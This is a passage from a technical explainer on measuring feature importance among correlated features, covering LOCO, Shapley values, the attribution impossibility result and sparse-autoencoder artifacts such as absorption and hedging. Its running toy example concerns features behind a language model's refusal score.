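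Their own measure builds on accumulated local effects. It moves a predictor a small step from real data points, records how the model's output changes, and adds up these changes across the predictor's range. The importance is the variance of the resulting curves. In an additive model, this equals the variance of the predictor's own term, so X1 would score 1 in both of our cases. At a correlation of 0.9, the small steps keep the inputs close to the training data, but with exact copies, any step in X1 alone moves the input away from the data.

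Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, change the question instead. They ask what LOCO would be if the feature were independent of all the others, while each kept its own distribution and the outcome depended on them as before. For a feature x and the remaining features z, this decorrelated importance is

ψ_0 = ∫∫ (μ(x, z) − μ_0(z))² p(x) p(z) dx dz

where μ_0(z) is the average of μ(x, z) over the feature's overall distribution. In case A it equals 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, and in case B it equals 1 for each, whatever the correlation. But the integral covers every combination of x and z, including the empty corners where a model has to extrapolate. In their later work, Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction a "Faustian bargain" for this reason. In one of their simulations, the outcome was 5·W plus noise and another feature was close to 3·W², so large parts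 of the space held almost no data. The estimated decorrelated importance of W came out far too low.

A cruder option in the 2021 paper is to remove every feature that correlates strongly with the one being scored, then compute LOCO. In case A, this would remove X1 before scoring X2, so X2 would score 0.81 even though the output doesn't use it.

Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. For X1 this gives 0.19/0.19 = 1. The normalized score equals the squared coefficient in any linear model and doesn't require predictions in regions without data, though correlation can still distort it when the relationship is curved. If features are exact copies, the score is 0/0, which they consider appropriate because the data can't determine the importance of a feature that never varies separately from the rest.

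Other researchers don't think the low scores that conditional importance gives correlated features need correcting. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of predicting house prices from the number of rooms, the surface area and the neighborhood. Rooms and area overlap, so someone interested in what each uniquely contributes has good reason to discount both. Chamma and colleagues use conditional importance to decide whether a measurement is worth acquiring on top of the others, as the doctor does in the earlier biomarker example. Du and colleagues also consider conditional scores well suited to selecting or compressing features, but not to describing which features carry a signal. They propose a separate measure for that, called disentangled importance.

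Reyero Lobo and colleagues also propose, as a minimal rule for any importance measure, that a feature should score zero exactly when it carries no information about the outcome beyond the other features. This rule doesn't settle the dispute, because both sets of scores in case A satisfy it. The conditional scores for X1 and X2 are 0.19 and 0, and the decorrelated scores are 1 and 0, so the dispute is only about how high X1 should score.

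For selection, 0.19 is the right score for X1, because someone who already records X2 reduces the squared error by only 0.19 by also recording X1. The score applies to one removal at a time. In case B with a correlation of 0.99, each feature looks dispensable because its score is only 0.02, but removing both would lose all 3.98 of the variance. Anyone who prunes features this way has to recompute the scores after each removal.

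A low conditional score is poor evidence against a claim such as "the model refused because its harmful-request feature was active". In case A, such a claim about X1 would be entirely true, yet X1 scores just 0.19. Likewise, when an SAE splits one concept across several latents that fire together, each latent may score near zero even if the concept drives the behavior.

### Scoring correlated features as a group

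One remedy is to score such features together. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) defines leave-one-group-out importance, which is LOCO with a whole group of features removed before refitting. In case B, the group of X1 and X2 scores 3.8, which accounts for all of the variance. In case A, the group scores 1.

Conditional permutation extends to groups in the same way. In *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023) predict each member of a group from the features outside it, then shuffle the group's residuals together, which preserves the relationships among them. They tested the method on 50 simulated variables in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 inside each group. In five of the groups, one variable influenced the outcome. The method identified important groups accurately and controlled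 false positives, even when the groups were highly correlated.

The main drawback of grouping is that even a correct result doesn't identify which variables in the group matter. Chamma and colleagues counted a group as important if at least one of its five variables influenced the outcome. In case A, the group's score would still be 1 if the model used X2 instead.

The result also depends on how researchers group the features. They can use prior knowledge or a clustering algorithm, but clustering can miss a relationship. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) reports such a case with measurements of wheat seeds. The algorithm failed to group one variable with two closely related ones, so the grouped method left its score unchanged, while another correction raised it substantially. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020)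 suggests clustering when prior knowledge is lacking, but warns that keeping the later statistical tests valid needs further work. Zhao and Williamson also allow groups to overlap, so a feature in two groups counts toward the scores of both.

Large groups can also hide opposing effects. If the refusal score were X1 − X2, the group's score would be 2·(1 − ρ), which is 0.2 at a correlation of 0.9 and approaches 0 as the correlation approaches 1. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) found the same decline in a simulation of two features with conflicting signals. The low score is correct for natural prompts, where the two effects nearly cancel, but editing just one of the features could still change the refusal score a lot.

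To avoid committing to one grouping, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest computing LOCO for the feature of interest, then adding the other features one at a time, starting with those most correlated with it, and recomputing LOCO after each addition. Apart from estimation error, the unnormalized score never falls as the group grows, and a sharp rise shows that the features share signal. In case A, the score rises from 0.19 to 1 starting from X1, and from 0 to 1 starting from X2. In case B, it rises from 0.19 to 3.8 from either starting point. The final score measures how much the pair contributes together, but dividing that amount between the two features requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value.

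## Dividing shared credit fairly

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, in which several players earn a total together and must split it. Each player receives the amount by which the total rises when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. In attribution, the players are features, and the total is the quantity the researcher wants to divide.

### The formula and its axioms

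Write v(S) for the value of a set of features S, which game theorists call a coalition, and d for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ w(S) · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ], with w(S) = |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight w(S) is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j in a random ordering.

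Let v(S) be the variance of the refusal score explained by the best prediction from the features in S. In case A, where the score is X1 alone, v is 0 for the empty set, 1 for X1, 0.9² = 0.81 for X2, and 1 for both together. The two features can be added in only two orders.

| Order of arrival | X1 adds | X2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| X1 first | 1 | 0 |
| X2 first | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.595 | 0.405 |

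X2 receives about 40 percent of the credit, although the toy model doesn't use it. In case B, where the score is X1 + X2, the first feature added accounts for 3.61 of the variance and the second for 0.19. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 1.9, so the two shares add up to the whole variance of 3.8, whereas the conditional scores left 90 percent of it unassigned.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four axioms, which Verdinelli and Wasserman list as follows.

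- Efficiency: the features' values add up to the value of the full set.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if the total is the sum of two value functions, a feature's value is the sum of its values under each.

X2 can receive credit in case A without violating the dummy axiom. The axiom applies to the value function v, and X2 is not a dummy under v because it adds 0.81 to the empty coalition. The result therefore depends heavily on how the researcher defines v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes the choice of v as often the most consequential modeling decision in Shapley-based attribution.

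### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

To value a coalition, a researcher needs to know what the model would output if it had only some of its features. The calculation above used the conditional version, which averages the output over the values that the absent features naturally take given the present ones. The interventional version draws the absent features without regard to the present ones. For a model f, the two averages are

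conditional: E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

interventional: E[ f(x_S, X_−S) ]

In the interventional version, the absent features keep their correlations with each other but lose their correlation with the features in S.

This removes X2's credit in case A. If only X2 is present, the researcher draws X1 independently, so the average output is 0 whatever the value of X2. The four coalitions are now worth 0, 1, 0 and 1, so X1 gets 1 and X2 gets 0. In case B, the first feature added contributes 1 and the second contributes 2.8. Each still gets 1.9, as in the other version, because the two features play identical roles.

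Software often uses Shapley values to explain a single output. The total to divide is then the difference between that output and the average output. For example, a prompt in case A with X1 = 2 and X2 = 1.8 has a refusal score 2 above average. The interventional version assigns all of that difference to X1, while the conditional version assigns 1.19 to X1 and 0.81 to X2.

The choice between the two became disputed because of SHAP, the software package that popularized Shapley values in machine learning. Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, defined the values using conditional averages but approximated them with independent draws, since conditional averages are hard to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation was conceptually right and that other researchers should stop trying to "improve" it.

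Janzing and colleagues separate the properties of a real object from the numbers fed into an algorithm. A person's income and age may affect each other in ways nobody fully understands, but the algorithm's inputs simply cause its output, and a programmer can set one and leave the rest alone. The average output after such a change is exactly the interventional average. Their simplest example is case A with exact copies, where two binary features are always equal and the output is the first. The conditional version gives half the credit to the second feature, which they consider plainly irrelevant.

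This reasoning applies to our two features because a researcher can edit either one separately. But if f is a probe, the interventional values, like permutation importance, describe only the probe.

The opposing argument is that the interventional version relies on extrapolation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management because independent draws create inputs that real data never contain, which can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. Shuffling creates such inputs too. For the earlier model that switches to X2 only when the two features differ widely, the interventional version credits X2 for behavior that natural prompts almost never trigger. The conditional version depends only on outputs for natural inputs, so it gives this model almost the same scores as one that always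 returns X1.

That dependence is also the conditional version's main weakness. If X1 and X2 are exact copies, conditional scores split the credit equally between them whether the model reads only X1 or only X2, so we can't use the scores to tell which one it reads.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious problems. The conditional version requires a second model of how the features relate, and the interventional version evaluates the original model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. One compromise is to keep the interventional calculation but fill in only values that produce realistic inputs. But with a correlation of 0.9, few realistic values of X2 remain once X1 is fixed, so the compromise loses much of the independence that made the interventional version informative.

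### Loans, genes and body mass index

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither version is right in general, and for each version it describes a case where that version is the better choice.

For the interventional version, Chen and colleagues consider rejected loan applicants who want to know what to change so that the bank's particular model will accept them. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and changed as many as ten of them to the average, one at a time from the top. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

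This result was almost inevitable because, in a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log odds change when someone sets the feature to its average. The experiment still shows how much applicants could lose by following the conditional ranking, which can lead them to change a feature that the model ignores. The experiment assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

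Conditional Shapley values can be the better choice when a researcher wants to understand the biology and uses the model only as a tool, as in a search for genes that influence how leukemia patients respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep one predictor from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley value recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional value, because a causal gene that the lasso had dropped could still get credit through its correlation with a gene that the lasso had kept.

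The elastic net, a relative of the lasso that spreads its coefficients over correlated predictors, gave a similar benefit. Its interventional values also recovered more of the true genes than the lasso's did, and fitting it took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation. Much of the advantage of conditional values in this experiment therefore came from the lasso's tendency to discard good predictors.

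Chen and colleagues also show that conditional credit depends on which features the researcher lists. Using health records for 25,535 people, they predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input. When they added it to the list of features to explain, it received credit, and the other features' credit fell. They suggest using this to check whether a model relies on substitutes for a sensitive attribute that its developers deliberately left out, though they note that simpler correlation analysis can also find substitutes.

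The same dependence would be awkward with a dictionary of SAE latents. Suppose we add an exact copy of X2 to case A. The conditional value of X1 falls from 0.595 to 0.46, and the two unused features get 0.27 each, which together is more than half the credit. With further copies, the value of X1 falls toward 0.19, even though the toy model and its outputs haven't changed. The interventional value of X1 stays at 1 throughout.

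### Whether the Shapley value improves on LOCO

When the total is explained variance, every term in the conditional Shapley sum is a LOCO score from a smaller model. X1's value of 0.595 is the average of its two LOCO scores, which are 1 when it is the only feature and 0.19 when X2 is also available. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values are far more complicated and computationally demanding than LOCO but "have little to offer beyond LOCO".

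Critics of Shapley values doubt that axioms written for games suit regression. The axioms refer to every possible submodel, yet most submodels predict badly, and it isn't clear why a feature's role in a bad model should count. The critics also see no reason to expect importance to add up when features interact. Unlike a LOCO score, a Shapley value has no direct interpretation. Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With d features there are 2^d coalitions, and even a random sample of coalitions has to grow in proportion to the number of observations, which can mean refitting a model thousands of times.

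Some statisticians have recommended Shapley values precisely because they give correlated predictors a positive score where LOCO gives zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman reply that this replaces one distortion with another. In their example, d features are exact copies, and the outcome is γ times the sum of all of them except X1. LOCO gives X1 a score of 0. Its Shapley value is (d − 1)²·γ²/d, so with ten features and γ = 1, the unused feature gets 8.1 out of a total of 81. (Verdinelli and Wasserman print γ²·d², but that would be 100, more than the whole total. By the efficiency and symmetry axioms, the ten copies must share 81 equally.)

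LOCO is no better at describing where the signal is in that example, because it gives all ten features a score of 0. Shapley values do add up to the total, but whether that justifies their drawbacks depends on whether anyone needs this property. In case A, the separate LOCO scores are more informative than their average. X2 scores 0.81 alone and 0 once X1 is present, which shows that X2 is a stand-in for X1. The average of 0.405 could equally belong to a feature with a modest effect of its own.

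Verdinelli and Wasserman see value in looking across submodels. They suggest changing the weights to favor submodels that predict well and whose other features are nearly independent of the one being scored. In two simulations, this brought the result closer to their decorrelated importance. They offer it as a proof of concept and still recommend normalized LOCO for general use.

### Scoring independent coordinates instead

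Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors, because the two versions of the Shapley value then agree. Du and colleagues base their three-step method, disentangled feature importance, on a similar idea.

1. Map the d features to d new coordinates Z that are independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Score each coordinate by its conditional importance. Independent coordinates carry no shared signal, so correlation can't lower these scores.
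3. Pass the scores back. Each feature receives a part of every coordinate's score, in proportion to the square of how fast the feature changes with that coordinate.

In symbols, let η(Z) be the best prediction of the outcome from Z, and let S_l(z) be the expected value of feature l when Z equals z. The importance of feature l is

φ(X_l) = Σ_j E[ Var(η(Z) | Z_−j) · (∂S_l/∂z_j)² ]

For jointly normal features with correlation matrix Σ, the default choice is Z = Σ^(−1/2)·X, which moves the features as little as possible on average. In the two-feature example, this gives

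X1 = 0.847·Z1 + 0.531·Z2

X2 = 0.531·Z1 + 0.847·Z2

The refusal score in case A is X1, so Z1 gets 0.847² = 0.718 of the credit and Z2 gets 0.531² = 0.282. Dividing these shares between X1 and X2 with the same squared coefficients gives X1 0.718·0.718 + 0.282·0.282 = 0.595 and X2 0.282·0.718 + 0.718·0.282 = 0.405.

Genizi's 1993 decomposition of R² for linear regression with correlated predictors gives the same shares. Du and colleagues prove that their measure, with this map, reproduces Genizi's decomposition when the features are jointly normal and the outcome is linear in them. Their general definition extends the decomposition to nonlinear relationships.

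The shares also equal the conditional Shapley values, but this doesn't confirm that 0.405 is the right share for X2, because the two rules reduce to the same formula for any linear model with two standardized features. They can differ when there are more features. If we add the exact copy of X2 to case A again, Genizi's decomposition gives X1 a share of 0.454, while X1's Shapley value is 0.46.

The result also depends on the map. Du and colleagues discuss another kind that takes the features in sequence, keeping the first as it is and using only the part of the second that the first can't predict. Starting with X1 gives X1 a score of 1 and X2 a score of 0.81. Starting with X2 lowers X1's score to 0.69 and leaves X2's at 0.81, so X2 ranks first even though the toy model ignores it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this dependence by describing disentangled importance as a family of estimands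 and treating the choice of map as part of the score's definition.

The scores also don't have to add up to the total. In Du and colleagues' example with two exact copies, the map puts all the shared signal into one coordinate, and each copy receives credit for the whole variance. Interactions also inflate the sum, because each one is counted once for every coordinate involved. Du and colleagues warn against taking a high score as evidence that a feature is indispensable. A high score means that the predictive signal shows up in that feature, which is true of X2 in case A, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether the model reads X2.

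### Why no ranking can satisfy everyone

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change which of two correlated features scores higher. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of the features can combine three properties that people usually want.

Let φ_j(f) be the importance of feature j in model f, such as its average absolute Shapley value. A ranking is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φ_j(f) is greater than φ_k(f). It is stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure can produce. It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

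The theorem assumes the Rashomon property. This property holds if, for any two features j and k in the same correlated group, j scores higher than k in some model and lower than k in another.

To prove the theorem, let j and k be two such features, and let f be a model that scores j higher and f′ one that scores k higher. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking must keep that order for f′, but a ranking faithful to f′ must put k above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts k above j instead, the same argument works with f in place of f′. Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

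This proof doesn't use correlation, which matters only because it makes the premise more likely to hold. If two correlated features play the same role in the data and training involves chance, each should rank higher in half of the runs. If one has a clearly larger effect, their order can be stable even when they are strongly correlated.

Caraker and colleagues found both patterns. They trained 50 models on breast tumor measurements with XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees one after another. Two measures of tumor size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48 percent, close to a coin toss. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2 percent of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. In a set of loan records, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. The subtitle's claim that no ranking works "under collinearity" is therefore broader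 than the paper's evidence.

In our example, case B fits the premise, since X1 and X2 have equal effects and small chance differences in training could rank either one higher. Case A may not fit, because any model that learned the refusal score accurately would give X1 the higher interventional value. Switching to conditional Shapley values does not solve the problem in case B, because Caraker and colleagues prove that it remains when the features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles.

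Caraker and colleagues propose training many models, averaging each feature's importance over them, and reporting a tie when the averages are too close to separate. This gives up completeness for the pairs whose order was arbitrary. On simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate to below 1 percent. For the two tumor measures, the flip rate was still 30 percent with averages of 25 models. It fell to zero with averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so there may have been no second average to compare with the first. By their formula, reducing that pair's flip rate to 5 percent would take about 120 models.

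To find out how common the problem is, they surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, with different seeds, and examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if any such pair had a flip rate above 10 percent, meaning that at least 3 of the 20 models disagreed with the others. By this standard, 52 of the datasets (68 percent) were unstable.

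The survey counted a dataset if even one pair of features among thousands could swap places in the ranking. The paper's introduction describes this as the "most important feature" changing, which is a narrower claim. The share of datasets counted rose from 35 percent of those with fewer than 20 features to 93 percent of the larger ones. The survey shows that some part of a typical importance ranking would change after retraining, but not how often the top of the ranking would.

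### One frozen model, many possible dictionaries

Interpretability researchers usually study a single language model with fixed weights. If the set of features and the scoring method are also fixed, each feature has exactly one score. Sorting the features by score gives a faithful ranking, which is complete unless two scores are equal. The ranking is also stable, because there is no second model whose ranking could differ. The Rashomon property doesn't hold, so the theorem doesn't apply. Caraker and colleagues say that one of the few ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to use a procedure that can produce only one model. When they turned off XGBoost's random sampling, all 50 of their models produced identical rankings.

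Random error in estimating the scores remains, but their experiment with small neural networks suggests that it can be a much smaller problem. Across 20 networks trained on the tumor data, 87 percent of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10 percent. When they kept one network and estimated its Shapley values 20 times, each time with a new random sample of 50 background examples, only 11 percent of pairs had a flip rate that high. With 200 background examples, the figure was 4 percent. A stable ranking can still be based on the wrong quantity, since the conditional Shapley value of X2 in case A would be 0.405 every time.

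The premise becomes relevant again when a claim goes beyond one set of weights. For example, "models trained this way refuse because of feature j" concerns every model the training procedure might produce. Caraker and colleagues have preliminary evidence from DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, using five different seeds. They ranked the words in test sentences by the model's attention weights, and for 14.5 percent of neighboring word pairs, the order differed between seeds. They caution that attention weights are not Shapley values, and that the result doesn't extend the theorem to language models.

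Retraining the SAE raises a different difficulty because it changes the list of features while the language model stays the same. Suppose one dictionary has latents for X1 and X2, and a second, trained on the same activations, has one latent for their sum and another for their difference, each rescaled to variance 1. (Real latents are mostly zero, so this is only a sketch.) In case B, X1 and X2 each get a Shapley value of 1.9 under the first dictionary. Under the second dictionary, the sum latent gets all 3.8 and the difference latent gets nothing. In case A, the second dictionary's sum latent gets 0.95 and its difference latent gets 0.05.

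The two latents in the second dictionary are independent, so the conditional and interventional versions agree on how much credit each one gets. But these latents have different meanings from the features in the first dictionary, so someone who wanted to know whether "harmful request" or "about to refuse" drives the score would have to translate the answer back into those terms.

The theorem doesn't cover this situation directly, because it compares the scores of the same two features in different models. A researcher would first have to match latents between dictionaries, for example by comparing their directions or the tokens on which they fire. If some pairs of matched latents then swapped order by score from one dictionary to the next, the Rashomon property would hold for the combination of language model and SAE, and the proof would apply unchanged. How often this happens is an empirical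 question.

Averaging credit over dictionaries would require the same matching of latents, and it doesn't help with a latent that has no counterpart. Credit for a whole group is less sensitive to the choice of dictionary. The two latents together receive the same total credit under either dictionary, because both pairs contain the same information.

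## Why features inside a language model are correlated

The two dictionaries in the last example describe the same activations, but the latents are strongly correlated in one and uncorrelated in the other. A correlation between latents can therefore come from the dictionary. It can also come from the text, when two properties tend to appear together, or from the model's computation, when the model computes one feature from another. The remedy depends on the source. New prompts can break a correlation that comes from the text, but not one that the model's weights enforce. If the correlation comes from the dictionary, a researcher has to change the dictionary.

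### Properties that occur together in text

In Wikipedia articles, "January" appears near "February" and "December" more often than near "August". In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how such patterns shape a network's internal directions. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million passages, and trained small autoencoders to compress each record into 1,000 numbers or fewer and rebuild it. Because there were more words than dimensions, the words' directions had to overlap, which is called superposition.

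Prieto and colleagues found that this overlap, which researchers usually treat as noise the network must filter out, can also help. Their autoencoder gave related words related directions, so the presence of "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". It barely recovered "Beatles" when that was the only word in a record, but it did much better in real passages, which also contained related words. This context improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages that contained "Beatles". A feature's reading can thus be high partly because features that usually occur with it are present. These autoencoders are far simpler than a language model, though they reproduce some patterns seen in real ones, such as the months forming a circle.

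Researchers can weaken a correlation of this kind by choosing prompts carefully. To separate "harmful request" from "about to refuse", they would add harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

### Features computed from other features

In a language model with fixed weights, the prompt's tokens determine every activation, apart from rounding differences, and the activations at one layer, taken over all token positions, determine those at every later layer. The model's activations therefore have no hidden causes of variation, whereas people of the same height differ in weight for reasons that a data set may not record. In a real model, the contribution of other activations would take the place of the independent noise that we added to X2 in the two-feature example.

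These exact relations can make conditional importance scores misleading. Suppose a "harmful request" feature sits at layer 10, the model uses it to compute an "about to refuse" feature at layer 12, and the refusal score depends on the second feature. If all the layer-10 activations are already known, "about to refuse" adds no information about the refusal score, so its conditional importance is 0. "Harmful request" also scores 0 when all the layer-12 activations are known. Both features help produce the refusal, but which one looks dispensable depends on the layer used for conditioning. In practice, probes use only some of the activations and can't fit every function, so their scores will rarely be exactly 0.

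Exact relations also exist within a layer. For example, any token that is "short" also starts with S. An SAE adds more relations. It computes a weighted sum of the activation vector for each latent, then sets weak sums to zero. If the dictionary has 64 times as many latents as the vector has dimensions, at least 63 of every 64 sums are exact linear combinations of the others, up to a constant. Setting weak sums to zero breaks the linear relation, but every latent is still a function of the same activation vector.

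### Splitting, absorption and hedging

In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace one broad latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found an example in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One latent fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Neither latent alone can explain everything the model does with words that start with that letter. Such a split is hard to detect from correlation. If each latent fires on 1 percent of tokens and they never fire together, their correlation is −0.01, close to the zero expected for unrelated latents.

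Absorption makes a general latent fail to fire on some of the words it should cover. In another of these SAEs, a "starts with S" latent fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent had only about a fifth of the general latent's cosine similarity to a "starts with S" probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

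To test whether this contribution mattered, Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty causes this. An SAE can reconstruct "short" with one active latent instead of two if it folds "starts with S" into the latent for the word. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model in which a general feature was active on 25 percent of inputs and a specific one on 5 percent, always together with the general one. The SAE learned one latent that fired for the general feature only when the specific one was absent, and another that fired for the specific feature and reconstructed both. The features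 have a correlation of 0.40, but the latents never fire together and have a correlation of −0.11, so studying the latents alone would give the wrong sign for the relationship between the features.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE they tested, and wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem in narrow dictionaries. When a feature has no latent of its own, a latent for a correlated feature may take in part of it.

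Their simplest SAE had one latent for two features. When the features fired independently, the latent learned the first feature correctly, and the SAE's constant term absorbed the average of the second. They then made the second feature fire on 20 percent of the inputs that contained the first and on no others. The latent now mixed the two features, and its component along the second was about a quarter as large as its component along the first. When the second feature was instead less likely to fire when the first was present, the latent had a negative component along the second.

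Hedging works much like a regression. The latent for the first feature also adds an estimate of the missing feature to the reconstruction, and a good estimate lowers the average squared error. When the two features had a weak positive correlation, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented this mixing. The penalty did not help when one feature implied the other or when the correlation was negative.

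To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had also been representing a feature that lacked its own latent, its direction should shift once that feature gets one. In one case, a new latent fired on links to CSS files, which control a web page's appearance. The old latent that shifted most along the new latent's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in such links. Shifts were largest in narrow dictionaries but exceeded the level expected from chance even with 65,536 latents. Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but makes absorption more common.

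### Too few active latents

Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature can mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studies this limit, called L0, the average number of latents active on an input. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, accepting a larger reconstruction error for a sparser description.

The experiment used five features in a space of 20 dimensions, with their directions all at right angles to each other. Each feature was active on 40 percent of inputs, so two were active at a time on average. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of features 1 to 4, and those four were uncorrelated with each other.

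An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE at this solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another. With a correlation of −0.4, they gained a negative component of feature 0 instead, and with a correlation of 0, they gained no component of other features. When L0 fell below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the original features.

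An example from their proof shows why training leads to the wrong answer. Suppose there are two features of size 1 and an SAE with two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. The first feature appears alone on 40 percent of inputs, both appear on another 40 percent, and neither appears on the rest. If each latent matches one feature, the SAE misses a feature whenever both are present. The squared error on those inputs is 1, so the average over all inputs is 0.4.

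If the first latent instead mixes the two features in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, the error rises from 0 to 0.31 when the first feature is alone but falls from 1 to 0.08 when both are present, so the average drops to 0.15. The SAE could reduce the error to 0 by changing the second latent too. The dictionary would then show absorption, with one latent for the first feature alone and another for the two together.

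The proof doesn't account for the negative components because it leaves out the SAE's constant term, and without that term training always favors adding a positive amount of the missing feature. The hedging experiment suggests that a constant term can supply the missing feature's average on every input. A latent then has to supply only the difference from that average, which is negative when the two features are negatively correlated.

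In a larger toy model, with 50 features and an average of 11 active, an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that had the correct features and the same L0. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by reconstruction error, and here they would reject the one with the correct features. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents remained correct.

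Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured mixing indirectly, by how similar the latents' directions are. Latents that share a mixed-in feature point in more similar directions, and in the toy models the average similarity was lowest at the correct L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this measure suggested an L0 of about 200 to 250, close to the L0 at which the latents worked best in probes. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. But the average similarity can be nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so it is better for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one.

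Mixing can mislead a researcher about which feature the model uses. In case A, where the refusal score is X1 alone, suppose the "about to refuse" latent includes 0.3 of the "harmful request" direction. Deleting this latent when its activation is 2 also lowers X1 by 0.6, so the refusal score falls by the same amount even though it doesn't depend on X2.

### A recurring cue in place of reasoning

Several research groups have looked for "reasoning features" by finding latents that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. Such solutions also contain recurring words, such as "wait" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity makes a latent more likely to capture such a cue than the reasoning that accompanies it. They model an activation on reasoning text as

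h = a·v + b·g

Here v is the direction of the cue. The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is spread randomly over many other directions and has an average squared length of 1. A common sparsity penalty adds λ to the loss for each unit of a latent's activation. This shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero.

Suppose a and b are both 1, g is spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.5. The cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The other coordinates are typically about 0.1, and only about 1 in 80 is larger than the cutoff of 0.25. The cue and the varying part start with the same average squared length, but the SAE keeps 56 percent of the cue's and, by Ma and colleagues' theorem, less than 1.5 percent of the varying part's. This happens even if the dictionary contains the right directions. Real reasoning is not random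 noise, and Ma and colleagues use this model only to motivate their experiments.

For each combination of language model, layer and reasoning data set, they selected the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations, this activated between 45 and 90 percent of the latents, including those with small effects. In the 14 combinations of the main experiments, between 23 and 66 percent of the latents showed a large effect (a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations).

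Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining latents with help from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For each latent, Gemini proposed a pattern that the latent might detect, wrote text with the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to remove the pattern. The text without reasoning counted against the latent if it produced more than half of the latent's highest activation on reasoning. The paraphrase counted against it if activation fell below 5 percent of that maximum. None of the 248 latents passed as a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down".

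This is a strict test, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a useful but imperfect detector could fail it. Ma and colleagues also accept that information about reasoning may be spread over many latents. But their results show that a large difference in activation between two kinds of text can't justify a label like "reasoning". A search that compares refusals with ordinary answers carries the same risk, since a latent might respond only to the apology that opens many refusals.

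### Overlapping directions and joint activation

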